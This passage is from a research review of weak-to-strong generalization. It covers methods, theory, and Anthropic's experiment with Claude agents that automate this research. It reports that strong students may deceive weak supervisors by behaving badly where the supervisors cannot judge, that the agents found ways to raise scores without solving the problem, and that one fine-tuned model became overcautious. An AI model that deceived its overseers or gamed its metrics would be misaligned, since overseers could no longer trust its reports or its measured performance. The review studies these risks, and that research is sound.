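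The survey's account of the results is accurate but selective. Cao and colleagues report that simple methods can greatly improve weak supervision, and that GPT-4, trained with the confidence loss and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. They don't mention that weak supervision recovered only about a tenth of the gap on reward modeling, the task most relevant to RLHF.

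### Other weak-to-strong methods

*Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) replaces the single supervisor with up to eight specialists, each trained to recognize a different eighth of the categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. A generalist teacher trains the student first. For each image, the method then picks the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's current guess, and discards labels on which teacher and student disagree too much. This raised PGR by more than 15 points over a single teacher. The student does imitate weak models, but its own guesses determine which one, so a confident mistake could lead it to a teacher that confirms the mistake. Liu and Alahi tested the method only on image recognition.

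**A small model that corrects a large one.** In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small models to take a question and another model's answer and write a better answer. The small model can copy whatever is already good, so it needs less ability than it would to answer from scratch. Judges preferred a 7B Aligner's corrections to GPT-4's original answers more often than the reverse, by 17.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 26.9 for harmlessness. Used this way, Aligner corrects the strong model's answers without training that model to imitate anything.

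Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned larger models on the corrected answers, which is imitation. A 70B model gained 61.6 points in harmlessness and 8.2 in helpfulness after supervised fine-tuning. A 13B model trained with DPO gained 68.4 points in harmlessness but lost 9.6 in helpfulness, because it had become overcautious and less informative. The original answers came from Alpaca-7B, even for the 13B and 70B students, so these students learned from one small model's corrections of another's answers. The experiment doesn't show what effect training on corrections of their own answers would have had.

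**A weak model that selects data or writes principles.** When a small model only chooses which examples a larger model trains on, the larger model isn't trained on the small model's answers. SAMI, the method in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024), also avoids imitation. A weak model writes several sets of principles, called constitutions, and the strong model answers each question under each constitution. Training makes each answer more probable under the constitution it was written for than under the others.

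According to Cao and colleagues, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy examples can rival models trained on hard ones, and Sun and colleagues used reward models trained on easy tasks to guide models on harder tasks. In chess, however, Burns and colleagues found that training on easy puzzles improved average performance, but on the hardest puzzles the models did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

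**Extrapolating from weights.** ExPO starts from two versions of one model, with parameters $\theta_0$ before preference training and $\theta_1$ after it, and continues in the same direction:

$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 + \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0).$$

This method resembles the reward extrapolation in the previous section, but it changes the parameters directly and requires no further training. The "weak" model is the same size as the "strong" one and differs only in being less aligned.

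Of these methods, only co-supervision and training on Aligner's corrections fit the survey's definition of imitation. The others use a weak model for a narrower purpose or don't use one.

### Transferring what a small model has learned

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) keeps the weak teacher but changes what the student learns from it. The paper first shows that imitating a weak teacher can make a stronger student worse. The teacher was a 1.5B model that scored 51.3 on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam after reinforcement learning. A 7B student started at 56.7, and ordinary on-policy distillation lowered its score to about 50.

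Direct on-policy distillation compares the teacher with an earlier version of itself. The student writes a response, and the training signal for each token is how much reinforcement learning changed the teacher's probability for that token:

$$r_t(v) = \log \pi_T(v \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{T_0}(v \mid s_t).$$

Here $v$ is the token, $s_t$ is the text so far, and $\pi_{T_0}$ and $\pi_T$ are the teacher before and after reinforcement learning. The justification is the identity behind DPO, run in reverse. If the teacher's training reached its optimum, the sum of these differences over a response equals the reward the teacher trained on, up to a scale and a constant. A penalty of strength $\alpha$ keeps the student near its starting point $\pi_S$, so the ideal student is

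$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_S(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{T_0}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability for some response from 0.1 to 0.2, and the student starts at 0.3. Ordinary distillation would lower the student's probability toward 0.2. Because the teacher's probability doubled, direct distillation with $\alpha = 1$ doubles the student's to 0.6, before rescaling.

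All three students improved, and all ended above the teacher:

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B teacher (reinforcement learning) | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B student | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B student | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B student | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Feng and colleagues most emphasize the 10-point gain of Qwen3-1.7B, but that student started slightly below its teacher. The 7B and 4B students, which gained between 3.2 and 8.3 points, are better evidence for weak-to-strong transfer because they started ahead of the teacher.

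The method also takes less compute than training the large model directly. In a separate comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs took about 160 hours for a 1.5B model and about 320 hours for the 7B model. Transferring the small model's improvement to the 7B model took about four more hours on eight GPUs, and the 7B model performed better this way than after 1,500 steps of direct reinforcement learning.

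The signal is reliable only where the small models' preferences are informative. Qwen3-1.7B scored 48.8 after training on responses of up to 2,000 tokens, but 45.6 with responses of up to 6,000. One plausible reason is that text late in a long response is unlike anything the small models would write, so the difference between their probabilities becomes mostly noise. The best value of $\alpha$ varied across model pairs, so Feng and colleagues adjusted it during training.

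In direct on-policy distillation, the student learns from a weak teacher without imitating it. The supervision was not weak, because the teacher had improved through rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems, which a program can check. The method reduces the compute needed to use such rewards on a large model, but it doesn't supply a reward for tasks where nobody can tell whether an answer is right.

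## Whether weak supervisors can align stronger models

Because the best models have no stronger teacher, Cao and colleagues consider weak-to-strong alignment one of the most promising routes to automated scalable oversight, but they have less confidence in the methods available in 2024. Nobody knew how to use a weak model that wasn't already well aligned, and the theories applied only to narrow settings. It was also unknown why current language models generalize from limited supervision so much better than earlier pretrained models did, and what can and cannot generalize this way.

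### The case for elicitation

The hopeful view is that weak labels only have to elicit abilities the strong model already has. In an example from Burns and colleagues, a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether code does what the user asked.

Two side experiments by Burns and colleagues support this. With five correctly labeled examples in the prompt, their largest models did about as well on many language tasks as they did after fine-tuning. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read an answer from a model's internal activations. With correct labels, a probe of the original strong model reached 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model reached 82%. If they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the probe reached 78%, noticeably better than the model's own answers. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the right answers easier to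 read from the model's activations, although the probe still needed correct labels to find them.

Cao and colleagues also argue that if alignment mainly changes behavioral norms, a supervisor can know less than its student and still be useful. According to the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" of Zhou and colleagues, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. Lin and colleagues compared models before and after alignment and found that the probabilities of stylistic words changed most, while those of words that carry knowledge changed little.

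Mengjie Ren, Boxi Cao and colleagues tested the idea in *Learning or Self-aligning?* (2024). They first used prompts with examples to find out how each base model already answered a set of questions. They then built several fine-tuning data sets that differed in how closely their answers matched the model's, and tested the trained models on similar questions, other questions from the same field and questions from different fields. Training on knowledge that conflicted with the model's own helped little on any of the tests and sometimes did harm. The best fine-tuning changed how the model behaved while keeping its knowledge consistent.

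This result supports elicitation, but it also suggests that weak teachers can do harm, because their wrong answers often contradict what the student knows, as the harmful data did. The evidence comes mostly from conversation and traditional language tasks. Cao and colleagues note that training in a specialized field can add knowledge, and that how alignment works in mathematics and coding remains open. They count almost any training after pretraining as alignment, so the argument covers only part of what they call alignment.

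### Theories of how a student can surpass its teacher

Charikar and colleagues (2024) proved a simple result for regression, where a model predicts a number. Let $d$ be the average squared difference between two models' predictions. Under their assumptions,

$$d(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le d(\text{teacher}, \text{truth}) - d(\text{student}, \text{teacher}).$$

The trained student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount the two differ. For example, if the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student differs from the teacher by 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

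The proof is geometric. The student's internal features are fixed, and training finds the function closest to the teacher among those the student can build from these features. These functions form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two is also in the set, and the set contains the true function. If the student cannot reproduce the teacher's mistakes, the teacher lies outside the set. The point in a convex set nearest to the teacher is closer than the teacher to every other point in the set, so the trained student is closer to the truth than its teacher. A student that could reproduce the mistakes would match the teacher and gain no accuracy.

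A developer can measure this disagreement without any correct labels, so the result would be useful if it held for real language models. But fine-tuning usually changes the features as well. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved a weaker result for classification. They showed that the student's error can be higher or lower than the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. So disagreement makes a gain possible but doesn't guarantee one, and training on weak labels tends to reduce that disagreement.

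Two papers from May 2026 examine what pretraining contributes. One of them, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026), uses a very simplified model. The inputs are random vectors that vary more in one direction than in the others, and the correct answer depends on a single direction. The model represents pretraining as principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction of greatest variation. If that direction is close enough to the one that determines the answer, training on weak labels moves the student closer to the correct direction. A student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, so in this model pretraining is necessary for learning in general, not just for learning from weak labels.

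They also tested real language models, using 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. The supervisors were models with about one billion parameters, which labeled which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless. Students built on Pythia beat their supervisor only after roughly the first 15 checkpoints, and their accuracy eventually leveled off. A linear probe's accuracy predicted success better than the pretraining loss did, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 in one case. That correlation is partly due to the setup, because the students were themselves linear layers trained on frozen models.

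In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) let the student's features change during training. They study two-layer networks and a reward that sums contributions from several tasks. Pretraining has already narrowed each task to a small set of possible directions, and a weak model that is accurate on one task helps the student find the right one. The number of examples needed depends on the size of that set, not on the number of input dimensions. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions, 128 of them relevant to each task, the student learned the target task and kept what it had already learned about another.

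This is elicitation in a precise sense, since the student finds something that pretraining had nearly located. But under the theorem, the student's error on the target task can't fall below the scale of the teacher's. The student surpasses its teacher by keeping other abilities that the teacher never had. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, students became more accurate than their supervisors on the same task.

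### Reasons for doubt

Burns and colleagues identify two ways in which their experiments may be too easy. One is that their student models copied small models' errors imperfectly, while a future model will probably predict human errors well. Under human supervision, it could learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it is capable of a better one. The experiments would then overstate how well weak supervision works.

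The other concerns the students' pretraining data. It contains human answers to questions much like those in the language tasks, so these abilities may have been unusually easy to elicit. No such text exists for superhuman tasks. Burns and colleagues ran a small test of this with images, using AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models pretrained on unlabeled images. The students became far more accurate than AlexNet. This shows that an ability can be elicited without labeled examples in pretraining, though object recognition is still a task people do well.

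A student might also behave well only in cases its supervisor can judge. Wenkai Yang and colleagues studied this in *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), using cases where two goals compete, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A strong model knows about many things its supervisor doesn't. Ideally it applies the supervisor's standard there too, for example by refusing to help with a dangerous drug the supervisor has never heard of. According to Cao and colleagues, the paper found that strong students may instead deceive weak supervisors to earn a high reward on the competing goal, and that putting a model of intermediate strength between them reduces the problem. "Deceive" here means behaving badly in cases the supervisor can't judge, whether or not the model intends to mislead. Average accuracy could hide this pattern because the failures are concentrated in those cases.

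*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) shows that two common methods leave errors that more data cannot remove. The paper treats a base model as a mixture of behaviors, and alignment as a change in how often each one appears. The first method, training on weak labels, passes on the teacher's bias. In the second, label refinement, the developer shows the strong model some weak examples and has it write new labels. If the strong model starts out using the wanted behavior 30% of the time, the examples might raise this to 80%, but it won't reach 100% as long as the examples are also plausible under an unwanted behavior.

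They contrast this with an idealized procedure that separates the strong model's behaviors, uses the weak labels only to identify the desired one, and trains on the strong model's own version of it. In a small test of teaching a persona with GPT-4o-mini, weak training lowered accuracy, while refinement kept accuracy but transferred the persona incompletely. The idealized procedure did well on both. This procedure may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where the behaviors are hard to separate. It also depends fully on the elicitation argument, because it can only select a behavior the strong model already has.

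The 2026 theory of pretraining has a similar limit. Yao and colleagues show that the bound on the student's squared distance from the truth levels off at a value that includes the term

$$\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2},$$

where $\phi$ measures how far the teacher's bias can distort training and $\mu$ measures how strongly training pulls toward the truth. Halving the teacher's bias cuts this term to a quarter. Pretraining gets the student into the region where the pull works, but it doesn't remove the term. Since this is an upper bound, a student could do better. In their simulations, however, long training slowly brought the student's error back toward the teacher's level.

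### Claude agents search for better methods

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and other Anthropic researchers reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had nearly closed the gap on one version of the problem. The teacher was a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a base model with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Students in the 2023 experiments usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap on this kind of task.

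Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results and code. Their combined 800 hours cost about $18,000.

Of the methods that Wen and colleagues explain in detail, the best scored 0.93. It works as follows:

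1. **Find a direction inside the student.** The program shows the strong model each pair of responses in both orders. It then searches the model's activations for a direction that gives opposite answers when the order is reversed. This takes no labels.
2. **Decide which end means "better".** The direction sorts responses but doesn't show which side people prefer. The program picks the side that agrees with most of the weak labels.
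3. **Train on filtered weak labels.** Examples on which the direction and the weak label agree count heavily, and the rest count for very little. The student goes through this data once.
4. **Refine without labels.** The program makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves toward those that make its predictions more confident and more consistent.

Sixteen students trained this way then combine their predictions. For the last step, let $p$ be the probability that the first response is better, and $p'$ the probability the model gives to whichever response comes first after the order is reversed. The score for one pair is

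$$\big(1 - |p - (1-p')|\big)\,|2p - 1|.$$

If $p = 0.9$ and $p' = 0.2$, the model favors the same response both times and scores 0.72. If both are 0.9, it favors whichever response comes first and scores 0.16.

The weak teacher contributes only the choice between two sides and one pass of labels, filtered by the student's own activations; the strong model supplies the rest. The high PGR is therefore good evidence that this student could already tell better responses from worse ones, but much weaker evidence that it learned a standard from its teacher. Consistency alone also can't identify quality, since a model that always prefers the longer response would be consistent too. Other methods relied more on the teacher. One trained first on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68.

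Wen and colleagues then tested two of the methods on mathematics and code, changing only their settings. The best method worked on both. The other, which depended on the strong model's own predictions, worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those predictions were much less accurate. These tests are important evidence because the agents also found unexpected ways to raise their scores without solving the problem.

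A trial at production scale was less successful. The researchers used a different method, which estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines the label with the strong model's preference. It had reached 0.78 on the small models, but when they applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the result improved by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The strong model's measured preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they measured these preferences badly, because they had the model choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first. The trial did not show whether the top method would work at that scale.

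The survey closes with the hope that models will eventually do alignment research themselves and so improve their own safety. Cao and colleagues cite OpenAI's plan to have models produce research proposals while people evaluate them. The Anthropic experiment shows that agents can already do the models' part of this plan for a problem with a numerical score. People still chose the problem, built the tests and gave each agent a different direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few ideas and did worse. Calculating PGR also requires correct labels. Wen and colleagues think a general solution to weak supervision would let automated research spread to problems without such scores, but researchers would first have to show that a method works where correct labels exist and then trust it where they don't.

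### Evidence that would settle the question

Weak supervision depends heavily on whether the strong model already has the wanted behavior. The best methods use the teacher to select something the student already has, so they should fail when it is missing. Researchers could test this by removing all examples of a skill from the pretraining text, letting the model learn the skill by trial and error, and then supervising it with a weaker model. If PGR stayed high, elicitation would not depend on having read human examples. If it fell sharply, most of the results so far would be weak evidence about superhuman abilities. An easier first step would be to repeat the Sonnet 4 trial with the top method and a better way of measuring the model's preferences.

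Human mistakes may be easier for strong models to copy than small models' mistakes, in which case the experiments with model supervisors would have been too optimistic. Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders supervise the strongest models. More generally, non-experts and a small model could label the same set of questions that experts can answer, with equal overall accuracy. The comparison should count how often strong models trained on each set of labels repeat the wrong ones, since overall accuracy doesn't separate copied mistakes from other errors.

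Finally, accuracy on tasks with known answers may not measure alignment. A student with a PGR of 0.97 picks the preferred response almost as well as a model trained on correct labels, but nobody has shown that it would behave well when acting on its own. Burns and colleagues propose using a weakly supervised reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning. If the language model learned to exploit the reward model's errors, the reward model's high accuracy would have been a poor measure of alignment. The test should include situations where goals conflict and the weak supervisor lacks the relevant knowledge, and experts should judge the behavior afterwards. Good behavior in these situations, across many domains and as the gap between supervisor and student widens, would be much stronger evidence than another high PGR.
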